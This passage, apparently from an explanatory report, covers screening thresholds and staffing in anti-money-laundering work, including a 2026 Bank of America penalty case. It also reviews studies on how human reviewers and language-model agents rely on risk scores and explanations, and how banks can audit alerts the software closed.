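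A correct label of 1 means that someone at the bank was suspicious enough to file a report. It doesn't prove a crime, and banks often never learn whether the suspicion was right.

### Two thresholds for 100,000 customers

Even with perfect labels, the bank would have to choose a threshold. Suppose it has 100,000 customers, of whom 500 launder money, and a model that can run at either of two thresholds. The higher threshold catches 80% of the launderers and flags 5% of the honest customers. The lower one catches 90% of the launderers and flags 12% of the honest customers.

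| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 400 | 450 |
| Honest customers flagged | 4,975 | 11,940 |
| All customers flagged | 5,375 | 12,390 |
| Launderers among those flagged | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Launderers missed | 100 | 50 |

At the higher threshold, roughly 12 of every 13 flagged customers are honest. This can happen even with a fairly good model, because 5% of the 99,500 honest customers is nearly 5,000 people.

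Lowering the threshold adds 7,015 customers to the review queue, of whom 50, or one in 140, are launderers. Among all customers below the higher threshold, about one in 946 is a launderer, so the extra reviews find nearly seven times as many launderers as the same number of random checks in that group would.

If each review takes two hours and an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the bank needs about nine more analysts to catch the extra 50 launderers. The lower threshold would also mean reviewing another 6,965 honest customers, or about 139 for each extra launderer caught. It is therefore worth adopting if missing a launderer does more than about 139 times as much harm as a needless review. People will disagree about whether it does, partly because the bank pays for the reviews while other people suffer most of the harm from laundering.

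Overall accuracy is a bad basis for choosing between the two thresholds, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.5% of customers correctly. The higher threshold classifies 94.9% correctly and the lower one 88.0%.

A better model could avoid much of the trade-off. If it caught 90% of the launderers while flagging 5% of the honest customers, the queue would be 5,425 people, 50 more than before. Changing the threshold can't achieve this, but better information might, such as a media score that reflects the one page that matters.

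A real bank can't fill in this table because it doesn't know about the 500. The higher threshold looks more efficient when judged by what the bank can count, which is flagged customers, hours and reports, unless the bank also examines some of the customers below the threshold.

### Bank of America's 20 points

Bank of America did examine samples below its threshold. For years they showed that it was missing reports, and it kept the threshold anyway.

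The bank monitored transactions with its own system, Event Processor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) against the bank's subsidiary Merrill Lynch describes how it worked. The system collected alerts from automated monitoring and from employees, grouped related alerts and gave each group a score. A group with at least 20 points became a case for an investigator. A group with fewer points could gain more from new alerts, but its old alerts expired uninvestigated after 13 months.

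Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) gives the fullest account of the October 2026 findings by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The 20-point threshold for a group to become a case was "initially set by stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023. The bank's tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors added only one point, so a group with no other points would have needed 20 of them to reach the threshold. Between 38% and 45% of groups just below the threshold warranted a suspicious activity report.

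Those figures aren't comparable with the one-in-140 figure above, because every one of these groups had already triggered an alert, and a report requires only a suspicion. But they are still very high for cases the bank had decided not to look at. The SEC found that some groups below 20 points led to reports more often than groups above. A threshold only makes sense if the risk rises with the score. If groups with 15 points were riskier than groups with 25, lowering the threshold would help, but the bank would also have to change how it awards the points.

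The bank changed them in 2021 and, on balance, lowered them. Legal 500 reports that the bank presented the change as "case load reduction" and treated some loss of reports as "permissible". In 2023 the global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The conclusion of the new version was that the system was "working as intended". An unwelcome result isn't a good reason to redo a test, though an error can be, such as the programming mistake Huyut found in the customers' birth dates.

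In December 2023 the bank finally lowered the threshold. It also looked back at groups that had fallen below the old one and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports. These covered nearly $4 billion of activity, an average of roughly $450,000 per report.

### Thresholds and staffing

Staffing seems to have been a big reason for the bank's reluctance. According to Legal 500, FinCEN found that management focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. When the bank lowered the threshold, it expected the number of investigations to double. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the projected increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, which would have required 750 more employees. That is about 21 investigations per employee per month, or roughly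 one every working day, so the staffing estimate doesn't look inflated.

A lower threshold is of little use without enough staff to handle the cases. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) cites findings by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured from 2019 to 2023 was never investigated. In 2024, the year after the bank lowered the threshold, it had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator. Some cases that would have expired below the old threshold may have just joined this backlog.

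Crowley and Priamursky also describe two shortcuts that switched off parts of the monitoring. If an analyst had once cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, so a single mistake could let matching payments through indefinitely. The bank also gave certain exempt customers zero points for cash machine activity and for structuring (splitting up payments to stay below a reporting limit), so no amount of either changed their scores.

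### Ratings that followed subpoenas

The customer risk ratings had a related fault. Legal 500 explains that the bank based them on subpoenas, which are legal demands for records, rather than on its own assessment of the customer. For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations.

A subpoena is a good reason to raise a customer's risk rating. But it arrives only after somebody else has become suspicious, and a launderer whom the police haven't noticed keeps a low rating. A model trained on such ratings would learn to recognise customers who resemble the ones the police already know about.

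FinCEN's findings about two online car auction customers show how much a risk rating can leave out. Between October 2020 and May 2025, the two received more than 680,000 money orders worth over $660 million. Many were consecutively numbered, were for round amounts, and came in sets totaling just under $3,000, the amount at which identification rules apply. This matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illicit money and export them. Yet the bank's quarterly customer reviews left out money orders and geographic trends, and Event Processor had only limited coverage of these deposits.

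Employees noticed one of the two customers anyway. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing its accounts, citing more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the money came from. The team that looked after the customer objected, calling it "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. A better score would hardly have helped, since the bank already had more than 100 cases when it decided not to close the accounts.

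Some customers also escaped detection after the threshold was lowered. They claimed to be in logistics or electronics, paid off credit cards belonging to unrelated people, and wired money to China "for goods". The bank failed to report hundreds of millions of dollars in such transactions on time, many of them made after the change.

The bank also took a shortcut with its own foreign branches and affiliates. Until late 2024, it ran only simplified checks on their accounts because they belonged to the same group, even though they served more than 250 non-bank financial institutions. The risk came from the branches' customers, and a low rating for the branch would not reflect it.

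### The penalties

On 13 October 2026 FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion and the OCC fined it $750 million. The OCC's penalty counts towards FinCEN's, so the bank doesn't pay both in full, as IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* reports. The US Treasury's sanctions office reached a separate $11.6 million settlement over 475 apparent sanctions violations, some of them due to poorly calibrated alerts and late updates to watchlists. The total of more than $1.21 billion is the third-largest penalty in the Treasury's history. In June, Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay $7.5 million for reports it failed to file because of the same 20-point threshold, without admitting the SEC's findings.

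Bank of America admitted FinCEN's findings, including that it broke the law "willfully" between January 2018 and July 2025. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough for a violation to be wilful, and that the government doesn't have to show that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

The OCC (2024) had already formally ordered the bank in December 2024 to correct its compliance program, citing late reports and an earlier fault in customer due diligence that the bank had failed to fix. More than a year later, the bank had completed few of the important steps, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC also found that the bank's own auditors had missed long-standing problems that OCC examiners later uncovered.

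Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* quotes a statement in which the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was "far along" with the remaining work. It isn't the only large bank with such problems. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026) reports that the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million in the same month, partly for breaching the rules on customer due diligence and identification.

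### What carries over to AI

Event Processor was a conventional automated monitoring system that added up points under rules people wrote. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. They argue that if a system with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry even greater risks.

The case supports this only in part. People could understand Bank of America's rules, but its samples showed that it was still missing reports. A bank can take the same kind of sample below a neural network's threshold without understanding how the network works. A neural network is harder to repair, though, because it has no single number to change. An employee could see that the rules gave a high-risk factor one point and change it to five, but developers would usually have to retrain a neural network with better data.

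That data would be a problem too. Suppose the bank had trained a model on its records from before December 2023, labelling each group of alerts 1 if the bank had reported it and 0 if it hadn't. Of every 1,000 groups just below 20 points, between 380 and 450 should have been labelled 1, but nearly all would have been labelled 0 because nobody had investigated them. The model could get excellent test results by imitating the points system, including the high-risk factors that were worth only one point. It would then repeat most of the old system's misses, and the 20-point threshold that caused them would no longer be visible.

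AI could ease the pressure on staff, however. McKinsey has seen other banks save roughly 40% of the human time on investigations. If Bank of America had saved 40% on every investigation, it could have done twice as many in only 20% more time, with about 150 extra employees instead of 750. This is a good argument for using AI, provided that the bank uses the saved time to lower the threshold. It could instead keep the threshold where it is and employ fewer people.

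The threshold depends on whether the bank first decides how many launderers it is prepared to miss or how many reviews it will fund. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit on how much suspicious activity it was prepared to miss. In the example with 100,000 customers, a bank that decided to miss at most 10% of launderers would have to choose the lower threshold and find the staff or software for 12,390 reviews. A bank that started with a budget for 5,375 reviews would have to choose the higher threshold and miss 20%, whether or not anyone considered that acceptable.

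## How reviewers use scores and explanations

A threshold determines which files reach a reviewer. Reviewers then improve the outcome only when they notice that the software is wrong about a file. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts handing a decision to an unsuitable system as over-reliance. People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

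### Why it is easier to agree

Suppose the analyst who opens Oleksandr Petrenko's file sees "38.8, ordinary check" at the top. They already know the software's score when they read the contract and the press coverage. The software is right about most customers, so they have good reason to expect it to be right about him. They can close the file if they agree, but to disagree they have to find evidence, write down a reason and perhaps explain to a manager why the importer's file took so long. If the manager counts closed files, they have even more reason to agree. A conscientious analyst could end up agreeing with the software nearly every time, and nearly all of those decisions would be correct.

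*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) draws on 23 interviews at a European bank between August 2020 and August 2021, while the bank was testing a model that scored alerts from 1 to 100. In one version, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts by itself, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, investigators saw whether an alert had high, medium or low priority and made the decision themselves. One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but said the priority label "influences me quite a bit". A capacity planner, who assigns alerts to investigators, said "I don't know the meaning of the scores", and added that planners were always asking why some were so low.

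Deadlines at the bank were very tight, and the planners tracked how many alerts each investigator closed or escalated. Anyone who closed an alert had to write a comment on the outcome, which was a small obstacle to careless closing. A language model that drafts the comment would remove that obstacle. The interviews are dated in one respect, because the bank's model produced only a score, while an analyst today may also get a finished argument. The interviews also can't show how often the label led to a wrong decision.

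Pay can affect whether people look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial, so participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact. An analyst with a target for closed files might avoid a procurement report for similar reasons.

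### Petrenko's score, factor by factor

A common answer to unexplained scores is feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered a score compared with a reference point, such as the average customer. With the bank's weighted sum, this only takes subtraction. Suppose the average customer has 12.3 points:

| Factor | Average customer | Petrenko | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
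| Country | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Political ties | 1.5 | 21 | +19.5 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Media | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1 |
| Total | 12.3 | 38.8 | +26.5 |

This attribution is accurate, but Petrenko's media score is only 9 because averaging diluted the 90 given to the report about the procurement inquiry. An analyst who sees that his political ties explain most of his score and that the press coverage adds one point would probably conclude that the coverage is harmless. With a media score of 90, the attribution would have shown +17.2 for the coverage.

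An attribution can correctly explain a score that is wrong about the customer. It does not test whether the inputs and weights are right, and it omits any article that the search did not find.

Models that learn combinations of factors need a more elaborate method, because a factor's effect can depend on the others. Suppose a brother in government adds 10 points on his own, selling medical equipment adds 4, and the two together add 20. If the brother comes first, he gets 10 points and the trade gets the remaining 10. If the trade comes first, it gets 4 and the brother gets 16. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders and gives the brother 13 and the trade 7. For n factors, the value of factor i is:

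φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when the model uses only the factors in S. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, relies on this formula.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) describes a model whose scores would have been easy to explain but useless to a bank. The model learned to detect fraud from synthetic mobile-money transactions, and its average precision, a measure of how well it ranked fraud above everything else, was 0.998 out of 1. But the program that generated the data had made the frauds easy to identify. The change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds, compared with 21.3% of legitimate transactions. Without the sender's balance, average precision fell to 0.768. An accurate attribution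 for the first model would presumably have put the balance near the top, which might have made a developer suspicious. Attributions are probably more useful for finding such problems than for helping an analyst with one file.

### Compliance staff in Georgia

The test closest to customer screening comes from a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025). Bagashvili gave four tasks to 52 of the roughly 60 anti-money-laundering employees at a Georgian bank. They reviewed a contract in Slovak, summarised a company from a Russian document, searched for adverse media about a company, and checked the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half the employees used a language model for the first and third tasks only, and the other half used it for the second and fourth only.

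With the model, the average time per task fell from 28.5 to 13.8 minutes, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%, and the corrections needed per task fell from 1.23 to 0.71. The participants were compliance staff doing realistic work, so the model probably did help them. However, the dissertation's abstract describes a different design, with five tasks and two separate groups.

However, Bagashvili didn't measure over-reliance. Employees using the model still fell about 16 percentage points short of full accuracy, and they may have made those errors themselves or copied them from the model. A tool can raise average accuracy and still lead people to accept mistakes they would have avoided alone. Tasks that took longer tended to have more accurate answers when employees used the model (a correlation of 0.44), but this link was weak without it (0.16), which suggests that checking helped. However,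 some tasks may have both taken longer and been easier to get right.

Newer work has done little to fill this gap. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews language-model tools for investigators and concludes that current evaluations largely omit tests with people. The closest evidence on over-reliance is older and comes from related jobs.

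### Three fraud analysts and seven versions of the screen

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed card payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model approved or rejected the clear cases, and the analysts judged the rest, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

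The researchers tested seven versions of the screen with 500 payments each. One showed only the payment data, and another added the model's score. Three more each added the six features that a real attribution method ranked as most important. The last two were placebos, one showing random features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. "Revenue lost" below is the loss from wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

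| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught | Escalated | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 48.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 49.3% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 38.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 40.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 38.7% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 56.3 | 38.7% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
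| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 29.9% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts an average of 28 seconds faster per case without costing the retailer more. About 22 of those seconds came from asking for help less often. The researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes, and the share of cases escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%.

The real explanations slowed the analysts down again and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The analysts caught a smaller share of fraud with every kind of explanation, but each version included only about 75 frauds, so this could be chance. Placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, so a bank that asked them whether the explanations helped would have got a misleadingly positive answer.

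An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy. But half the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, the analysts couldn't escalate, and every error counted equally, whatever the purchase price. A bank that tests its own tools should therefore use a realistic share of bad customers and weight errors by their cost.

Three analysts is a very small sample, and the order of the versions may have affected the results, because the analysts got used to the explanations and may have learned to ignore them. A card payment also takes only a minute to judge, and a complaint from the cardholder usually reveals whether the judgment was right. An analyst may spend hours on Petrenko's wealth and never find out whether the answer was right, and so would have even less chance to learn when to distrust the software.

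### Lay people with loans and criminal records

Experiments with untrained participants are less like reviewers' work, but they measure over-reliance directly because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with advice from an AI, which was wrong in four cases. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw how important each feature was to the model overall, and a third saw how much money the lender could expect to gain or lose with each decision.

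People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with feature importance, and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The increase to 70.9% could be chance (p = 0.14), so the study is better evidence that explanations didn't help than that they did harm. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed 81.6% of the correct recommendations. But their decisions were no more accurate than the AI's advice (66.1% compared with 66.7%), because they rejected enough correct recommendations to cancel out the gains from rejecting wrong ones.

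Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 explained how each detail about a person might have contributed to another model's prediction of their income or risk of reoffending. The study's 284 participants made predictions with the other model's advice, some with GPT-4's analysis and some without. The analysis didn't significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task, whether people saw it all at once or one point at a time.

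One possible reason is that GPT-4 had to justify the recommendation whatever it was. It had no access to the workings of the model that made the prediction, so it gave wrong predictions the same kind of support as right ones. Compliance software can easily have the same fault if a language model writes the explanation for a score that another system produced.

### If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong

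Suppose software recommends closing 10,000 alerts, and 500 of them should go to level 2 instead. Multiplying the 500 by the rate of over-reliance gives the number of wrong closures that get past the reviewers:

| Over-reliance | Wrong closures accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 62.0% (no explanation) | 310 |
| 62.5% (feature importance) | 313 |
| 70.9% (predicted outcomes) | 355 |
| 95% | 475 |

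The three middle rates come from lay people whose AI was wrong in a third of cases and who had seen it fail during training. The bank's AI is wrong in one case out of 20. Professional reviewers know more but may also trust this software more, so the true rate at a bank could be well above or below 62%. The bank can't determine the rate from its ordinary records, because even a reviewer who accepted all 10,000 recommendations without reading anything would be right 95% of the time.

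Ignoring good advice can cause more errors than over-reliance when most of the advice is good. Averaged over the three groups in Jakubik and colleagues' study, participants rejected 35.1% of the wrong recommendations and 18.4% of the right ones. If an AI recommended closing 10,000 alerts and was wrong about 500, reviewers with those rejection rates would catch about 176 of the wrong closures but needlessly escalate about 1,750 of the correct ones. The total number of errors would rise from 500 to more than 2,000. Reviewers who caught 176 wrong closures would avoid adding errors overall only if they rejected less than about 1.9% of the correct ones.

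A bank might still accept ten needless escalations to catch one case that deserved a closer look. Rejecting a correct recommendation to escalate is worse than a needless escalation, because the bank then misses the case. If reviewers reject 18.4% of correct recommendations to escalate, they would close 184 of every 1,000 such cases.

### A language model as the second reviewer

An AI agent might be well suited to checking scores because it doesn't get tired or have targets to meet. Sharma tested one on 60 transactions, half of them fraudulent, that a statistical classifier was unsure about, having scored them between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from late 2024. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with the five largest attributions, the connections between the accounts, and the most similar known cases of fraud and of legitimate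 activity. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give a written reason.

The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%), whereas treating every case that scored at least 0.5 as fraud gave the right answer in 43 (71.7%).

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 37 | 6 |
| Classifier wrong | 2 | 15 |

The agent and the classifier disagreed eight times, and in six of those the agent replaced the classifier's right answer with a wrong one. In all eight, the classifier's score was above 0.5, but the agent answered "not fraud" because the transaction looked more like a known legitimate case than a known fraud.

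In one case, someone made a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the withdrawal a score of 0.677. The agent called that score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it still answered "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate example was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraud was at 0.072. A supervisor who read the explanation would find the facts correct and the reasoning orderly, and would object only if they knew that similarity to one old case is weak evidence.

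Eight disagreements are too few to prove that the agent was worse. If each were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. A newer model might also do better. But the agent had more information than the simple cut-off at 0.5 and showed no sign of improving on it. The agent also never escalated a case, although all 60 were difficult.

Sharma then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent and the classifier disagreed and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma designed it after seeing the results, and no rule that relies on disagreement can find the 15 cases in which both were wrong. An agent that has seen the score adds little by agreeing with it. Even if a person had resolved all eight disagreements correctly, 15 of the 52 answers on which the agent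 and classifier agreed would still have been wrong.

### Citations and counterfactual checks

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, put much tighter limits on their language model. For each money-laundering alert, it received a small set of numbered items of evidence, such as the transactions, the customer's profile and the bank's policy. The model had to cite these numbers and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. A program rejected answers with invented citations or wrong amounts, and the model had to try again.

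The researchers also added counterfactual checks, which change one fact and test whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose the model recommends escalating Petrenko and gives the procurement report as the reason. The system removes the report and runs the model again. If the recommendation and the reasons stay the same, the report probably wasn't the real reason.

The table compares five methods on synthetic data. Precision and recall refer here to the alerts that each method escalated.

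| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Statistical model of payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – |
| Language model with evidence bundle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The evidence bundle accounted for most of the improvement, and the full system had the best F1 of the five. Its citations were nearly perfect, but it missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and nearly half of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Together with Sharma's results, this suggests that restricting a language model to numbered evidence improves its decisions, but that they can still be wrong far more often than its citations.

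A citation in this study is valid if it refers to an item in the bundle. The item also has to be relevant, which is harder to check automatically. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Makes the Decision?* with a language model that judged money-laundering cases and quoted regulations. They kept the facts of each case but replaced the relevant rules with rules that didn't apply. A small Llama model still flagged 90% of the cases it should have flagged. It raised 123 flags with the wrong rules, and in 50 of them it quoted one of those rules word for word as its basis. The system's citation check accepted every quotation because the words appeared in the source.

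The same study found that the written reason may come from a part of the system that had little influence on the decision. Its system for monitoring Bitcoin transactions included a language model that judged each case and a fixed rule that flagged any transaction linked to a high-scoring wallet. Chaughule and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit among the parts, and attributed about 94% of the flags to the fixed rule. The language model's argument, which a reviewer might check, was therefore usually not what had caused the flag. A bank can avoid this problem by recording which component raised each alert and showing that to the reviewer first.

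### Judging before seeing the score

Analysts see the score before they have formed a view, and the most direct remedy is to hide it until they have. Gerlings and Constantiou suggested removing it from investigators' screens, but a capacity planner objected because the scores help to put urgent alerts first. Firms could show the scores only to planners.

Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts were right 76.6% of the time without the score and 82.2% with it, so removing it permanently would make decisions less accurate. It would be better to have the analyst record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then let them change their mind. This is a form of cognitive forcing, the term researchers use for designs that make people think before they accept advice. Earlier experiments reviewed by Li and colleagues suggest that it can reduce over-reliance, but those experiments weren't about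 customer screening, so for compliance staff this is still only a recommendation.

Language models also follow risk scores, and Chaughule and colleagues tested hiding the score from them. When they gave a small Llama model identical evidence with a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90, its verdict followed the score almost every time. Even when the facts clearly contradicted the score, the small model followed the score in 96% of runs, compared with 16% for a larger Llama model. All the models in the study were much weaker than today's best.

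Hiding the score worked badly because another agent had been able to see it while collecting the evidence. A simple program could tell a high-scoring transaction from a low-scoring one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using features such as the number of searches and failed lookups. A human analyst could pick up the same hint from an unusually thick file. To test independent judgement, the bank would have to collect the evidence before calculating the score, or search equally hard for everyone. It would also need enough reviewers, because without the score the small Llama sent every case to a person, including all 80 harmless ones. With the score, it had sent half of the harmless ones.

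### Asking for evidence on the other side

A file that recommends an ordinary check for Petrenko could be required to begin with the best reasons against one. The procurement report would then appear on the first page, even if it added little to his score. Torres and colleagues required their model to list such evidence, but they tested this requirement only as part of the whole system and measured the software's decisions. Whether the list makes a human reviewer less likely to accept a wrong recommendation is untested. If every file includes three routine objections, analysts will probably learn to skip them.

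Li and colleagues have tested a related remedy on people. Their program estimates the right decision by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would decide alone. It also predicts how the person will react to each piece of GPT-4's analysis. It shows only the pieces likely to move the person towards the estimated right decision, and stops when more would not help. In a second experiment, this reduced over-reliance and made people significantly more accurate.

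That is the most encouraging result with people in any of these studies, but it would be hard to reproduce. The program needs a record of which past decisions were right, and a bank often doesn't have one. It also steers the reviewer towards its own estimate of the answer. If that estimate is wrong, the program will steer the reviewer towards a mistake just as effectively, and the bank will lose the reviewer's independent opinion.

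### Planted errors and time to read

A bank can measure over-reliance in its own staff by planting files with wrong recommendations in the queue. Jakubik and colleagues did something similar, including four bad recommendations among 12. No study here tested whether the practice makes compliance staff more careful, so using it for that purpose is only a recommendation. Measuring over-reliance this way is straightforward if the bank plants enough files. If reviewers accept 62 out of 100 wrong recommendations, the true rate is probably between 52% and 72%. If a single analyst accepts six out of ten, the range is 26% to 88%. A bank can therefore judge a team fairly quickly, but it would be unfair to judge one person on a few files.

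The planted errors should resemble those the software makes. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant but also easy to spot. Removing the procurement report from a file like Petrenko's would be more revealing, because it would show whether anyone asks why there is no local press coverage. The bank should also include unusual-looking files with correct recommendations. Otherwise the safest strategy for a reviewer is to reject anything odd, and the bank will have replaced over-reliance with unwarranted distrust.

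Explanations don't help an analyst who has no time to read them. Li and colleagues cite research in which people under time pressure followed AI suggestions blindly, and Bagashvili's link between time and accuracy is consistent with this. But none of the studies varied the workload of compliance staff to find out how many files a day are too many. A bank could test this by giving randomly chosen analysts a lower quota for a few months and comparing how many planted errors they and their colleagues catch.

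A bank could also make it easier for analysts to overrule the software when they want to escalate a customer than when they want to clear one. Escalating would take one click and a short note, while clearing would require a colleague to agree. Nobody has tested this rule with compliance staff either, but in Sharma's experiment it would have sent all eight disagreements to a second reviewer, including the six frauds that the agent had explained away.

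## Checking the customers and alerts the system cleared

If software wrongly closes the alert on Oleksandr Petrenko, nobody will notice unless the bank goes back and checks. Most of the figures a bank collects are about the alerts that stayed open. According to the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, firms measure transaction monitoring by figures such as the number of alerts and the share that lead to a suspicious activity report.

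These figures can be excellent even when the system misses most of the cases it should catch. For example, two systems might each receive 10,000 alerts, close 9,500 and escalate 500, of which 400 prove justified. Both are right about 80% of the alerts they escalate. But if the first wrongly closed 10 alerts and the second 1,600, the first caught about 98% of the alerts that mattered and the second only 20%. A bank that examines only the 500 escalated alerts can't tell which system it has. If the software starts closing more of the doubtful alerts, the bank may even see this as an improvement, because a larger share of the escalated alerts will usually turn out to be justified.

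### Rechecking 300 closed alerts

The simplest remedy is to draw closed alerts at random and have someone investigate them from the beginning. Say the software closed 100,000 alerts last year, and the bank rechecks 300 and finds no errors. If a share p of all the closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

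(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So up to about 1% of the closures, or roughly 1,000 alerts, could be wrong. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. But if 200 of the 100,000 closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 55% of the time.

Larger samples lower the limit in proportion. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of alerts checked.

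| Alerts checked, no errors found | Upper bound | Wrong closures possible in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A bank can also combine its samples over time. If it checks 300 alerts a month and finds no errors for a year, the bound falls to about 0.08%, provided the software and customers stayed much the same.

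All of this assumes that the people who recheck the alerts recognise every error. In Jakubik and colleagues' loan experiment, lay people who were given no explanation accepted 62% of the software's wrong decisions. If reviewers who see the software's decision first do the same, they will notice only 38% of the errors, and the upper bound for a sample of 300 with no errors found will rise from 1% to 2.6%. So here too, the bank should hide the software's decision until the reviewer has reached their own.

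### Sampling where errors are likely

Most closed alerts are easy, so reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on cases that nobody would get wrong. A bank can do better by sampling doubtful cases more heavily. In Huyut's test, nearly all the listed people DeepSeek cleared had a small discrepancy in their birth date, so closed alerts with such discrepancies would be a good group to sample separately.

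In the example below, 5,000 of the 100,000 closed alerts are doubtful, and 180 of the 200 wrongly closed alerts are among them. The bank reviews 300 alerts either way.

| | Doubtful | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong closures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Random sample: alerts reviewed | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Random sample: errors found on average | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
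| Sample by risk: alerts reviewed | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Sample by risk: errors found on average | 7.2 | 0.02 | 7.2 |

With the same amount of work, reviewers find 12 times as many errors, and the chance of finding none falls from 55% to less than one in 1,000. The bank then has to weight the results by group. All seven errors came from the 200 reviews in the doubtful group, which contains 5,000 alerts, so the estimate is 7/200 × 5,000 = 175 wrong closures, with a 95% range of about 70 to 350. Without weighting, seven errors in 300 reviews would give an error rate of 2.3%, or 2,300 wrong closures. The bank could stop auto-closing alerts in the doubtful group. At ten minutes an alert, people could review all 5,000 in about 830 hours, roughly half of one analyst's working year.

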